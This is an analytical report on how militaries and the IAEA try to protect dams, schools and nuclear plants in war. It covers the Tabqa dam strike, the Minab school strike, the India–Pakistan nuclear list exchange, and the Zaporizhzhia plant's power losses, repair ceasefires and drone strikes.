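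An ammonia plant fits the description of a Category I site, but none of the Category I codes is for the chemical industry. A search by code alone would therefore miss the plant unless a command had added it.

A second check may catch a hazardous site that the first misses. Before an attack, analysts draw a circle around the aim point and look for hazards inside it, including the fertiliser plants and refineries named in the instruction. If the target could release toxic or radioactive material, or if planners cannot shield such a site nearby, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency has to model the plume. For dams and raised waterways, the Naval Oceanographic Office estimates the deaths from flooding. Analysts add these deaths to the casualty estimate, and the decision may go up to the defence secretary or the president. The method assumes that the weapon and its guidance work as designed, so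 it does not account for a drone that jamming has pushed off course.

Only the regional commander or a designated representative may take a site off the list. Staff then add a second, "hostile" code to the record, move the site to the target list and note the date and the reason. Forces may strike a listed site without this paperwork if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using it for military purposes and the strike is urgent, or if troops are under fire from it. These exceptions let soldiers taking fire from a school, for example, respond without waiting for headquarters to amend a database.

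### The strike of 26 March 2017

Tabqa, Syria's largest dam, holds back a 25-mile reservoir on the Euphrates, above a valley where hundreds of thousands of people live. In early 2017 Islamic State had a small garrison in the dam's towers, and the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led force backed by the United States, were advancing on it. According to EA WorldView, the American-led coalition feared that Islamic State would release the water on the troops downstream.

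*A Dam in Syria Was on a 'No-Strike' List* (Philipps, Khan and Schmitt, 2022), published in the New York Times almost five years later, is the fullest account of the strike. Two former senior officials told the reporters that Task Force 9, a secret American special operations unit, had called it in. According to the shortened version in Jordan News, *A dam in Syria was on a 'no-strike' list*, a B-52 first dropped bombs set to burst in the air, which would spare the concrete. When the enemy fighters did not leave, the task force asked for three 2,000-pound bombs set to explode on hitting the structure, including at least one BLU-109 bunker-buster. The Times of Israel's *Risking thousands, US targeted massive Syria dam* dates the attack to 6 March, probably a typo for the 26 March given in the original investigation.

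The Jerusalem Post reports that the task force had ordered an assessment from DIA engineers, who advised against hitting the concrete parts of the dam with any bomb or missile. They thought small weapons such as Hellfire missiles were acceptable only against the earthen sections. They warned that a critical malfunction could cause a flood that killed tens of thousands of people.

Workers later found an unexploded bunker-buster five floors down in the control tower. Experts told the Times that the whole dam might have failed if the bomb had gone off. The strike still wrecked equipment in the control room, and the water pumps seized. Flooding then short-circuited the electrical equipment, and without power nobody could let water through the dam. Fighting had also damaged the crane that could have raised the emergency floodgate, so the river had no way past the dam.

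Engineers in Islamic State territory telephoned former colleagues on the government side, who alerted the Russian military, and a Russian officer rang the American operations centre in Qatar. Within a day Islamic State, the Syrian government, the SDF and the United States had agreed to pause the fighting. Turkey held back water upstream. A team of 16 workers, drawn from all sides, repaired the crane and eventually opened the gates.

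The Times reported that the reservoir "quickly rose 50 feet" and nearly spilled over the top. The figure is doubtful because the lake covers roughly 600 square kilometres, so a 50-foot rise would take about nine cubic kilometres of water, or around three months of the river's flow at 1,000 cubic metres a second. The level may already have been high, or the 50 feet may have been measured over a longer period. The engineers' view that the dam came close to disaster does not depend on this figure.

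That same week, a coalition airstrike killed three of the people who had repaired the dam: a mechanical engineer, a technician and a Syrian Red Crescent worker. Truthout's *US Bombed Syria Dam on ‘No-Strike List,’ Risked Killing Thousands of Civilians* quotes the Times on a task force drone that circled over the community beside the dam as the three drove home in a van. The strike hit the van more than a mile from the dam. News reports at the time, such as Business Standard's *Warplanes target Syria's Euphrates Dam workers*, put the toll at two dead, with others wounded, citing the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group. When the Times published its investigation in 2022, the American military had not acknowledged the deaths.

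Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign, dismissed the allegations of American involvement as "crazy reporting". Two days after the strike he said that "the Tabqa Dam is not a coalition target", and that when coalition forces attacked military targets at or near the dam, they used munitions that leave no crater.

### The self-defence shortcut and the military's answer

Task Force 9 called the attack in as a self-defence strike, so the unit did not need permission from higher up. The Times obtained a military report on the request through a lawsuit. The report gives the purpose as "terrain denial", or keeping the enemy from using a piece of ground, and does not mention enemy fire or heavy casualties. Workers at the dam remembered Islamic State fighters being in the northern tower as usual that day, but no battle.

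Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the air war, confirmed the use of three 2,000-pound bombs but denied that anyone had sidestepped procedure. He said the bombs had hit only the towers attached to the dam, and that the command had approved limited strikes on the towers in advance, after an analysis found that such strikes were unlikely to cause structural damage. He said the dam's survival had proved the analysis right. He also said that the SDF had suffered heavy casualties that day while trying to take the dam, and that the operation had kept Islamic State from using the dam as a weapon.

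The dam's survival proves little, because the bomb designed to break through concrete did not explode. The analysis, as Urban described it, dealt with structural damage, while the danger that day came from failed pumps and gates that would not open. His point about prior approval is stronger. A senior defence official likewise said that the task force had acted within guidance set by Townsend and did not have to notify top leaders first. If that is right, the towers were already closer to what the instruction calls a restricted target, a lawful target that forces may attack only within set limits. The dam's entry on the no-strike list would then have made it look better protected than it was.

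The instruction's first exception could also cover more than the former officials' criticism implies. Armed fighters were in the towers, so the towers were clearly in military use, and the argument would be about whether the strike was urgent. The request for "terrain denial" makes an emergency hard to believe. Former and serving personnel told the Times that the task force justified most of its airstrikes as self-defence, including many carried out when no troops were in danger. Nobody in the unit was disciplined over the dam.

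Schmitt, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls the no-strike issue "a legal red herring" because hitting a listed site does not in itself violate IHL. The strike still had to meet the customary rules, including proportionality. Schmitt accepts that ignoring the list may be relevant to whether an attacker took proper precautions, and the engineers' written warning would matter for the same reason.

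Tabqa was correctly listed, so software that blocked strikes on every listed aim point would have covered it. But the software would also have needed an emergency override, and the people who claimed self-defence on 26 March would presumably have used it. A narrower override might have done more good. It could have allowed air-burst bombs for troops in trouble but required a senior commander's approval before a bunker-buster was used at a Category I site.

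### Records that go out of date

A protected site can also be hit without an override if the record itself is wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A preliminary American military inquiry found that the United States carried out the attack, which killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

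The building had once been part of the military base next door. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) reviewed showed that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, that its watchtowers were gone and that it now had a painted sports field. The DIA's coding still labelled it a military target when the data reached Central Command. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first some confusion about why the building was on the target list.

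AI was involved, but nobody has shown publicly how much it contributed. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that planners used the Maven Smart System, software that combines surveillance and other intelligence, to help identify targets for the campaign, and that they had reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the preceding weeks. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, although the article's headline names only AI.

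Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged old intelligence for officers to re-verify, and that senior officials passed over the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams, drawing on the same CNN report, adds that the targets went onto a strike list anyway. If the sources are right, people overrode the software's warnings much as people had overridden the no-strike list at Tabqa.

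No public account establishes whether the school had its own entry on a no-strike list. Under the 2015 instruction, commands must compare their no-strike and target lists for conflicts. That comparison should have exposed the error if the school was listed, but would have found no conflict if it wasn't. The instruction also calls for commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver, when they estimate civilian harm. According to a footnote, this limit does not set a schedule for updating the database itself, so a wrong label can remain there for years until someone checks a newer image.

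Chemical sites are more exposed to this kind of error than large dams and reactors, which do not move and rarely change function unnoticed. A warehouse can switch from storing paint to storing chlorine in a week, and a tank that was full when an analyst recorded it may be empty on the day of the attack.

### Lists that enemies share

The owner of a site knows best what is there, so each side can help keep a list accurate by listing its own sites and giving that list to the enemy. India and Pakistan do this under their non-attack agreement, signed in 1988 and in force since 1991. They exchange the latitude and longitude of their nuclear installations every 1 January and must report changes as they occur.

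The exchanges began in 1992 and have continued through several armed clashes between the two countries. The agreement covers research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant amounts of radioactive material, and Article 56 leaves out most of these. It makes no exception for plants that support military operations. Muthukumar, in Völkerrechtsblog, sees the arrangement as evidence that states will accept practical restraints when they see nuclear danger as a shared weakness. He suggests that the IAEA could support similar steps elsewhere, such as notification practices and safety-zone templates agreed before a crisis.

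Few legal rules are easier for a machine to apply than such a list. It defines "nuclear installation" as a set of coordinates that both governments accept, so a planning system can reject an aim point without recognising a cooling tower or judging how many deaths count as severe. Because the agreement has no military-use exception, the system would not have to determine what the plant's electricity was used for.

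A latitude and longitude mark a point, but a nuclear site can cover several square kilometres and depend on power lines that run far beyond its fence. The agreement sets no distance that attackers must keep, so somebody would still have to choose the margin. The lists omit dams, chemical works and any installation that its owner prefers to keep secret. Neither government publishes its list, so outsiders cannot check for omissions. Nor can either side see whether the other has loaded the coordinates into its planning software, so the promise rests mainly on both countries having reactors to lose.

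## Zaporizhzhia: occupation, power supply and the attempt to agree a protection zone

Russia and Ukraine have no agreement like the one between India and Pakistan. Since 2022 they have negotiated through the IAEA over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Ukraine owns and Russia occupies. They have never agreed on a protection zone around the whole plant, but they have agreed to nine short ceasefires around its damaged power lines.

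### Capture, shelling and shutdown

Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, stands on the south bank of the Dnipro river at Enerhodar, the town where its staff live. Its six reactors entered service between 1985 and 1996 and have a combined capacity of 5.7 gigawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Russian troops fought their way into Enerhodar and took the plant on 4 March 2022. No army had attacked and occupied a working nuclear power plant before. The fighting damaged a training centre, a laboratory and an administrative building. Ukrainian staff kept running the reactors under Russian guard, and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, sent in its own people.

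By that summer the river was the front line, and Ukrainian forces held the north bank. Russia moved troops and heavy equipment into the plant. IAEA inspectors later found military vehicles in the turbine halls and reported up to 40 on the site. Ukraine accused Russia of firing from the plant at the towns of Nikopol and Marhanets across the river.

Shells landed on the plant repeatedly in August 2022. On 5 August they hit its 750-kilovolt switchboard, shutting down three transformers and disconnecting one of the three running reactors from the grid. Russia told the Security Council that Ukrainian artillery was responsible, and Ukraine said Russia had staged the attack. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, studied public footage of several months of shelling and concluded, partly from the direction of the craters, that the fire had come from Russian-held territory.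 The IAEA, which has kept a team at the plant since September 2022, has not publicly blamed either side.

The operators shut the reactors down as the power lines failed. On 25 August a fire on the ash dumps of the neighbouring coal-fired power station cut the last 750-kilovolt line, and the two reactors still running lost their connection to the national grid. For a few days in September one reactor ran only to power the plant's own pumps, until the operators took it offline on 11 September. Two reactors were kept hot for a time to provide steam and heating for the plant and the town (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA's Grossi holds talks with Russia*). By late 2024 all six were in cold shutdown, with their water below boiling point. The IAEA opposes restarting any of them while the plant's safety is in jeopardy. Since the loss of the Kakhovka reservoir in 2023 the plant has drawn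 its cooling water from wells.

### From ten power lines to one

Before the war the plant could draw on four 750-kilovolt lines and six 330-kilovolt lines, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. By early 2025 it depended on two. The main line, the 750-kilovolt Dniprovska, crosses the river. The backup, the 330-kilovolt Ferosplavna-1, reaches the plant through the switchyard of the coal-fired station. Both come from the Ukrainian grid, so the plant's Russian managers depend on Ukrainian electricity to cool the fuel.

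The Dniprovska line went down on 24 March 2026, and in late November Grossi was still trying to get an agreement to repair it and the substation that feeds it. Ferosplavna-1 is the only line left. One line is more than enough while the plant is shut down. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that owns the plant, put the plant's consumption in September 2026 at 11 megawatts. But if the line fails, the plant will have to rely on its diesel generators alone.

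By the IAEA's count, the plant had lost all off-site power 28 times by 5 December 2026. Eight losses came before the end of 2023, and then there were none for 19 months. The ninth, in July 2025, lasted just over three and a half hours, according to the IAEA's *Update 300* (2025). Three more followed by the end of that year, and the other 16 came in 2026. Energoatom's *Repeated blackouts at the ZNPP accelerate equipment degradation and increase safety risks* (2026) gives 26 losses up to 13 August, one more than the IAEA had counted by then.

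Many of these outages were brief, including one on 26 April 2026 that lasted about an hour. Energoatom warns that even short outages do harm, because frequent short runs strain the diesel generators. Long outages are more dangerous because the generators burn fuel that trucks have to bring through a war zone.

The plant's longest loss of off-site power began on 23 September 2025, when attacks that each side blamed on the other cut the Dniprovska line. The Ferosplavna-1 line had been out since May. The plant ran on diesel for 30 days, and its Russian-appointed managers said that no other nuclear plant had ever done so for as long. Grossi called the situation "not sustainable" (Davenport, 2025, *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia*).

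*Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reports that the plant lost all outside power three times in eight days in August 2026, on the 1st, 4th and 8th. Staff raised the water level in all six spent-fuel pools so that they would take longer to boil if the diesel ran out. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the last diesel delivery had come in March and that fighting had held up the next one, planned for May. On 20 August, military activity north of the river cut the Ferosplavna-1 power line again, and the plant spent 18 days on its generators.

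The plant lost its external power supply for the 27th time on 8 November 2026. *Power to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant cut, restored, IAEA says* (Hyatt, 2026) reports that, according to the IAEA, the outage lasted several hours and the agency did not know where the line had failed or why. The article also mentions ten hours, but that is the time between the IAEA's two announcements. The clock times in h.ua's *Запорізька АЕС відновила живлення після 27-го знеструмлення* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest, give an outage of about 15 hours.

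The 28th loss of off-site power began on 25 November and lasted eleven days in freezing weather. Four of the plant's 19 emergency generators started automatically. To save diesel, staff later stopped two of them, turned off the heating on the site and shut down every pump that removes heat from the reactors, keeping only the fuel-pool pumps at Units 1 and 6 running. They could shut down the reactor pumps only because the fuel had been cooling for years. The water in the reactors warmed slowly, and staff planned to restart pumps from time to time to keep it within limits. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days with two generators running.

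### The seven pillars

In March 2022, as Russian troops were seizing nuclear sites, Grossi set out seven conditions that a site needs to stay safe in a war. The IAEA calls them the seven pillars. Its first inspection team at Zaporizhzhia reported in September 2022 that the plant met none of them in full.

| Pillar | What the team found in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Physical integrity of the site | Shelling had damaged a spent-fuel facility, transformers and switchboards |
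| Working safety and security systems | Soldiers controlled access to the plant, and military vehicles stood near safety equipment |
| Staff who can decide without undue pressure | Rosatom staff demanded daily reports and confidential information, and workers could not enter some areas |
| Secure off-site power | Three of the four main lines had failed |
| Open supply routes | Spare parts for the diesel generators arrived mostly through employees' personal contacts |
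| Radiation monitoring and emergency response | Shelling had interrupted monitoring for about a day, and the military administration had taken over the emergency centre |
| Reliable contact with the regulator | The plant could reach Ukraine's nuclear regulator only by mobile phone and email |

The pillars describe the conditions for a safe plant, which made them a useful checklist for the inspectors, but they contain no instructions to either army that a commander could have turned into orders. The fourth, for example, requires secure power from the grid but does not specify who must stop firing at which pylon.

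### The protection zone

The same report, dated 6 September 2022, proposed a "nuclear safety and security protection zone" around the plant, which both sides would have to agree to. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described a version of it to the Security Council that day. First, neither side would fire at the plant or from it. Then Russia would withdraw all its troops and equipment from an agreed perimeter, and Ukraine would promise not to move into the vacated area.

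The second step required far more of Russia than of Ukraine, because Russia would give up ground it held while Ukraine would only refrain from taking it. In August a Russian foreign ministry spokesman had already rejected a demilitarised zone, saying it would make the plant more vulnerable. Moscow argued that its troops protected the plant from Ukrainian attack, and it claimed to have repelled a landing by more than 250 Ukrainian marines on 3 September. The evidence for that landing is poor, since the only video was staged, but Ukrainian forces did try to retake the plant during the war. Russia therefore had some reason to doubt that Ukraine would stay out of the plant if Russian troops left.

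Ukraine would not accept a zone that left the Russians inside it. Energoatom had called in August for a demilitarised zone with international peacekeepers, and after the first IAEA visit President Zelensky criticised the agency for not demanding demilitarisation. A ceasefire around a plant that Russia still garrisoned would have protected the garrison too, and might also have looked like acceptance of the occupation. On 15 September the IAEA's board voted 26 to 2, with Russia and China against, to call on Russia to leave the plant.

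On 5 October President Putin signed a decree transferring the plant to Russian jurisdiction, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ZNPP reconnects to grid*. After that, withdrawing would have meant leaving what Moscow called its own property. Nuclear Engineering International also reports that the Russian foreign ministry has since said the IAEA's experts are at the plant only with Russia's consent.

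Grossi kept negotiating in Moscow and Kyiv through the winter. The two governments could probably have settled technical details such as the zone's radius, but they did not agree on who would hold the plant afterwards, and a safety agency had nothing to offer either of them in exchange for the plant. In March 2023 Grossi said he was moving away from a territorial zone and would concentrate on the acts both sides should avoid.

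### The five principles

On 30 May 2023 Grossi presented the result to the Security Council, as five principles that apply only to Zaporizhzhia:

1. Nobody should attack the plant or attack from it, and above all nobody should target the reactors, the spent fuel, other critical equipment or the staff.
2. Nobody should use the plant to store or base heavy weapons, such as rocket launchers, artillery and tanks, or soldiers who could attack from it.
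3. Nobody should put the plant's off-site power at risk, and all efforts should go into keeping it available and secure.
4. Everyone should protect the structures and systems essential to safe operation from attack and sabotage.
5. Nobody should do anything that undermines the other four.

The principles go further than Article 56 of Additional Protocol I in two ways. Article 56 requires each side to "endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives near a plant, whereas the second principle rules out heavy weapons there altogether. The third principle protects the power supply wherever the lines run, while Article 56 covers little beyond the plant's surroundings. But the principles are not a treaty, and neither government signed them.

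The five principles also avoid the question that prevented agreement on a protection zone, because Russia can satisfy all of them without leaving the plant. Russia told the Security Council that the proposals matched what it was already doing. Ukraine's ambassador answered that they had to include a demand for Russian withdrawal. Grossi told the IAEA's board in January 2026 that the principles had wide support, "including by the parties directly involved in this conflict". Even so, at least 20 of the plant's 28 complete losses of off-site power came after he had presented the principles. The cause of some is unknown, but the IAEA has linked several to military activity.

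### Ceasefires the size of a repair site

The 30-day outage led to the first repair ceasefire. AP's *The UN nuclear watchdog seeks a local truce to restore power* (2025), based on two diplomats and confidential documents, gives the IAEA's proposed terms. Fighting would stop within a 1.5-kilometre radius, an area of about seven square kilometres, while crews repaired the Dniprovska line on Russian-held ground. A second zone of the same size would then protect work on the Ferosplavna-1 line on the Ukrainian side. IAEA experts would monitor the repairs, which would take seven days, from 11 to 17 October 2025.

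Each government also had to guarantee the crews' safety. A European diplomat told AP that Ukraine had done so and that Russia had missed the deadline, while a Russian diplomat said preparations were under way. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia proposes temporary cessation of fighting near Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2025), Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, spoke of a "quiet period" in which crews would repair one line on each side, and said the decision needed "a fair balance".

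Work started on 18 October, a week late. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP*, specialists first cleared mines, since both zones lay in an active combat area. Technicians then replaced broken cables, insulators and the damaged arm of a pylon while the IAEA team watched, and on 23 October the Ukrainian grid operator switched the line on.

The crews also found damage that the agreed zones did not cover. Two cables on Ferosplavna-1 had broken 1.8 kilometres from the coal station's switchyard, and the IAEA had to approach both governments again. A new ceasefire on 7 November let technicians repair a cable between two pylons about three kilometres from the plant. A zone this small needs an accurate damage survey beforehand, which is hard to get when mines and gunfire keep surveyors away.

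Later ceasefires followed the same pattern. The table gives eight of the nine.

| Start | What crews repaired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2025 | Dniprovska, on the Russian-held side | Power back on 23 October |
| 7 November 2025 | Ferosplavna-1, near the plant | Reconnected on 8 November |
| December 2025 | The link from the coal station's switchyard to the nuclear plant | Repaired |
| January 2026 | Ferosplavna-1 | Reconnected on 19 January |
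| 27 February 2026 | The coal station's switchyard | Reconnected on 5 March |
| 5 June 2026 | Dniprovska, on pylons in the river | Injuries on the first day; the line was out of service in August |
| Early September 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, north of the river | Power back on 7 September |
| 5 December 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, north of the river | Power back the same evening |

Monitoring has two parts because the front line crosses the power lines. The IAEA team based at the plant observes work on the Russian side. For the January repair, another team travelled from Vienna to the front line, according to the IAEA's *Update 337*. In February and March, the resident team visited the coal station's switchyard after the mine clearance, recorded which components were broken and checked the work every day. The monitors can report completed repairs and any shooting, but they cannot stop the shooting.

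The June ceasefire was the hardest to arrange. World Nuclear News reported that the damage was at the top of tall pylons in the Dnipro, across the line of control, and that the two sides agreed on precise times and coordinates. On the first day, some Russian soldiers were injured while clearing mines. Likhachev said Ukrainian drones had struck the plant that afternoon and injured three engineers. The IAEA said the incident was under investigation, and Ukraine said it remained committed to the ceasefire, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief calls for restraint, adherence to ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia* (2026). Even if Likhachev's account is right, the strikes may not have broken the ceasefire, because the plant may have been outside the agreed coordinates.

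### Why the governments agreed to repairs

A repair ceasefire does not change who controls the plant. Fighting stops across a few square kilometres for some days, no soldier has to leave a position permanently, and either side can resume fighting there afterwards with little lost. Russia could keep its claim to the plant without Ukraine having to recognise it. Ownership remains unsettled, and Rostampour notes that the United States and Russia have each proposed arrangements for the plant's future, both of which Ukraine opposes.

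Both governments also needed the lines repaired, because a meltdown would contaminate land that Russia holds and land that Ukraine holds or wants back. Neither could do the repairs alone, since the damage was on both banks and the electricity came from Ukraine. Likhachev's formula, under which each side repaired one line, gave both a visible share of the work. The protection zone had offered no such exchange, since Russia would have had to make nearly all the concessions.

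The shortage of diesel may have done more than the design of the ceasefires to bring about agreement. The first ceasefire came after the plant had spent more than three weeks on generators, and the seventh came when Grossi was warning of a blackout. But the January and February ceasefires, and the one in November 2025, restored a backup line while the main line was still working, so the two sides have also agreed when no blackout was imminent.

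Agreement has still been slow. The IAEA was negotiating over the Dniprovska line in April 2026, but the ceasefire for it began in June, more than two months after the line failed. Giving guarantees can also be politically damaging. After Ukraine gave its guarantees in October 2025, unnamed sources in the Russian media presented them as an admission that Kyiv could not control the risks from its own shelling.

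The ceasefires also do not protect a line after the repair crews leave. Ferosplavna-1 came back on 19 January 2026, and military activity reportedly cut it again on 10 February. It came back on 7 September, failed for unknown reasons on 8 November, and went down again on 25 November. A lasting ceasefire along the lines would address this, but it would have to cover a much larger area. A strip extending 1.5 kilometres on either side of a line covers three square kilometres per kilometre of line, so protecting even 20 kilometres near the front would mean stopping the fighting across some 60 square kilometres for as long as the agreement held. It would be much harder to get two armies to agree to that, although it would still not require Russia to leave the plant.

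Like the lists that India and Pakistan exchange, the repair zone gives both sides the same coordinates, and it also sets fixed hours. Commanders can apply it to artillery as easily as to drones by ordering their units not to fire into the zone during those hours. It cannot protect the repair crews from a stray weapon or from a unit that never received the order.

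## Zaporizhzhia: the drone strikes of 2024 to 2026

The repair ceasefires covered pylons and switchyards but never the plant's buildings or the town of Enerhodar, both of which drones have hit. The public record of these strikes comes mainly from IAEA statements. The agency's inspectors visit an impact site when the plant's Russian management lets them, and the statements distinguish what the inspectors saw from what plant officials told them.

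### The reactor dome and the perimeter road, 2024

On 7 April 2024 the plant came under direct attack for the first time since November 2022, according to the IAEA's *Update 220* (2024). Inspectors found drone remnants at all three impact points they visited. One was the roof of the Unit 6 reactor building, where they saw superficial scorching on top of the dome and score marks on a slab under water tanks. The target there seemed to be surveillance and communication equipment. At another impact point, outside a laboratory, they saw blood beside a damaged military logistics vehicle. While the inspectors stood on the roof, Russian soldiers fired at another approaching drone, and something exploded near the building.

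Some reports made the attack sound worse than *Update 220* does. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency chief condemns drone strike on Zaporizhzhia nuclear power* (2024) reports that Grossi confirmed at least three direct hits on the reactor containment structures, but the update puts only one of the three impact points at a reactor. The Arms Control Association's *Drones Hit Zaporizhzhia Reactor Building* reports that four days after the attack, Grossi told the IAEA's board of a "direct hit on the reactor dome of Unit 6".

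Nuclear Engineering International reported that, according to the plant's management, the first drone landed beside the canteen, damaged a truck delivering food and injured three employees, and other drones then struck the cargo port and the dome. It is not clear whether the food truck and the military logistics vehicle were the same truck. This matters because a truck supplying soldiers is a lawful target, while one supplying the canteen is not. The IAEA did not describe how the drones were guided. The hit on the rooftop equipment suggests a pilot with a camera, but that is an inference from the damage.

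Two days later the inspectors heard rifle fire and then a loud explosion at 11:05. The plant's management later said that a drone had detonated at that time on the roof of the training centre, about half a kilometre from Unit 1. It would not let the team see the building, citing military security. According to the IAEA's *Update 221* (2024), the team also asked to visit the sites of four other attacks the plant had reported since 5 April, including one on the port, but did not get into any of them. The inspectors could confirm that they had heard an explosion, but not where it was or what had caused it.

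Ukraine denied responsibility. Andriy Yusov of Ukrainian military intelligence called the training-centre strike a Russian false-flag operation and said that Ukraine did not carry out "any military actions or provocations against nuclear facilities", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine again denies Russian claims it attacked Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2024). The second claim was not true of the whole war, since the timeline in the World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine* lists Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian forces stationed at the plant on 22 July 2022. Those strikes were aimed at soldiers, not reactors, but they show that Ukraine had been willing to send armed drones into the site. Russia and Ukraine each asked for the emergency board meeting that followed the 2024 strikes.

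On 17 August 2024 a drone's explosive charge went off on the road between the plant's two main gates, just outside the protected area. The IAEA's *Update 245* (2024) places the blast close to the ponds that cool essential equipment and about 100 metres from the Dniprovska, the plant's main power line. The IAEA team went there at once and thought the damage looked like the work of an armed drone. Nobody was hurt. Russia and Ukraine routinely accused each other of endangering the plant, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA urges 'maximum restraint from all sides' at Zaporizhzhia* notes. The crater's location doesn't show whether the drone was aimed at the road, the ponds or the power line, because jamming can easily push a drone a hundred metres off course, though a pilot with a working video link would rarely miss by that much.

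Most of the next incidents were further from the reactors. In September 2024 the plant reported a drone attack on a transport workshop four kilometres away, where the IAEA team found a hole in one roof and two slightly damaged trucks. That December a drone severely damaged an IAEA vehicle during a staff rotation, according to the IAEA's *Update 279*. In mid-2025 the plant's management said six drones had damaged vehicles near the cooling pond, and inspectors found burnt grass near one of the spots (IAEA's *Update 299* (2025)). They also saw damage at the top of Enerhodar's city hall, about five kilometres from the plant (IAEA's *Update 302* (2025)). They could not immediately confirm the time or cause of other damage in the town, according to the IAEA's *Update 305* (2025).

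### The workshop and the laboratory, spring 2026

Staff deaths began to mount in April 2026. On the 27th the plant told the IAEA that a drone had killed a driver at its transport workshop. In *Update 348* (2026), the IAEA attributes this information to the plant and reminds both sides of the third of the agency's seven pillars, which concerns staff. The plant's management blamed Ukraine, which had not responded when Island FM published *Worker killed at Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant after Ukraine drone strike*. The Russian news agency Interfax (2026) reported that the IAEA would investigate "a Ukrainian drone strike", although the IAEA statement it quoted did not mention Ukraine.

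Six days later a drone hit the plant's external radiation laboratory, about four kilometres from the perimeter. Inspectors who visited the next day found damaged weather instruments, which staff said no longer worked, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA confirms damage to ZNPP*. In an accident, emergency teams would need wind readings to predict where a radioactive cloud would go. The plant blamed Ukrainian forces in a statement quoted by New Kerala (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Russia strikes Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant* (2026) described the IAEA as documenting the aftermath of a Russian attack, but the agency had not named an attacker. No public evidence shows how either drone was guided.

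### The turbine hall and the burnt optical cable

On 30 May 2026 a drone hit the turbine hall of Unit 6, which is right next to the reactor. Grossi said this was the first time since April 2024 that military activity had directly affected the site, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine’s nuclear sites* (2026).

The inspectors saw the outside of the hall the next morning. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says turbine building damage 'consistent with impact of a drone'* reports that they found a damaged metal access hatch several levels up, some debris, and burnt remains of optical fibre on the ground. They had to shelter from drones and gunfire during the walk. Over the following days they found a hole in the wall and damaged cladding on an empty pipe a few metres from the point of impact. Radiation levels stayed normal. The management said it would patch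 the hole, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA warns of dangerous military activity near all of Ukraine's NPPs*.

The fibre is the best physical clue to guidance in any of these strikes. If it came from the drone, a pilot was probably watching the hall on a screen as the drone flew into it. Rosatom said that control by cable ruled out an accident, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Hits Captured Nuclear Plant in Ukraine* (2026). That claim is slightly too strong, because a cable can snap and a pilot can misjudge the last few metres. The pilot may also have been aiming at something on or beside the hall, as someone apparently did on the reactor roof in 2024. Still, a person probably chose the hall or something very close to it as the target.

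The IAEA reported the fibre on the ground but did not say that it came from this drone. Old cable is common where armies fly fibre-optic drones, although burnt fibre near fresh debris makes that explanation less likely. Russian forces also had sole access to the site overnight before the inspectors arrived. Even if the fibre did come from this drone, it would not show who flew it, because both armies use such drones.

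The Ukrainian military argued on technical grounds that it could not have done this. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Nuclear blackmail* (2026), the military said that the nearest section of the front was about 50 kilometres away, that the Ukrainian-held town of Nikopol was at least 10 kilometres away across the old reservoir, and that Ukraine had no fibre-optic drone with the range to reach the plant. It also said it had no drones that carried a shaped charge of five to six kilograms, which the damage Russia described would have required.

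The 50-kilometre figure is irrelevant if the pilot launched from the Nikopol side. By 2025 both armies were flying fibre-optic drones well beyond 10 kilometres, so range alone doesn't rule out Ukraine. Range and warhead together make a better argument, because a longer cable leaves less payload for explosive. But Ukraine estimated the charge before any inspector had been inside, and a smaller one might have been enough for a metal hatch. The military also pointed to the smoke screens around the plant, which would certainly hamper a pilot, but only while the smoke lasted.

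Ukraine's foreign ministry asked why Ukraine would strike its own plant, which it wants back. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that Ukraine deliberately attacked a reactor. It is a weaker reason to doubt a strike on Russian equipment on or inside Unit 6's turbine hall, since IAEA inspectors had found military vehicles in the plant's turbine halls earlier in the war, though nobody has shown that any were in that hall on the day. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s MFA rejects Russia’s claims of alleged attack on ZNPP* reports that the ministry also linked the accusation to an upcoming IAEA board meeting, which was due to review reports that treat the plant as Ukrainian. The timing is weak evidence, because the board meets about five times a year and the plant's management had been reporting drone attacks since April.

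Russia took its case to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe on 2 June. A caption in the Russian delegation's slides, *Attack on Nuclear Safety* (2026), describes IAEA experts inspecting damage "caused by a Ukrainian drone". The experts had confirmed that the damage was consistent with a drone, but not that the drone was Ukrainian.

Better evidence may have existed. A fibre-optic drone trails its cable roughly along its flight path, so the last few hundred metres could show which direction it came from. The spool and electronics may carry serial numbers. Neither would be conclusive, because a pilot can circle before attacking and an army can use captured equipment, but together they would have been stronger evidence than either government's arguments about motive. Based on what is public, somebody probably flew this drone into the hall on purpose or very nearly so, but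 it is impossible to say for which army.

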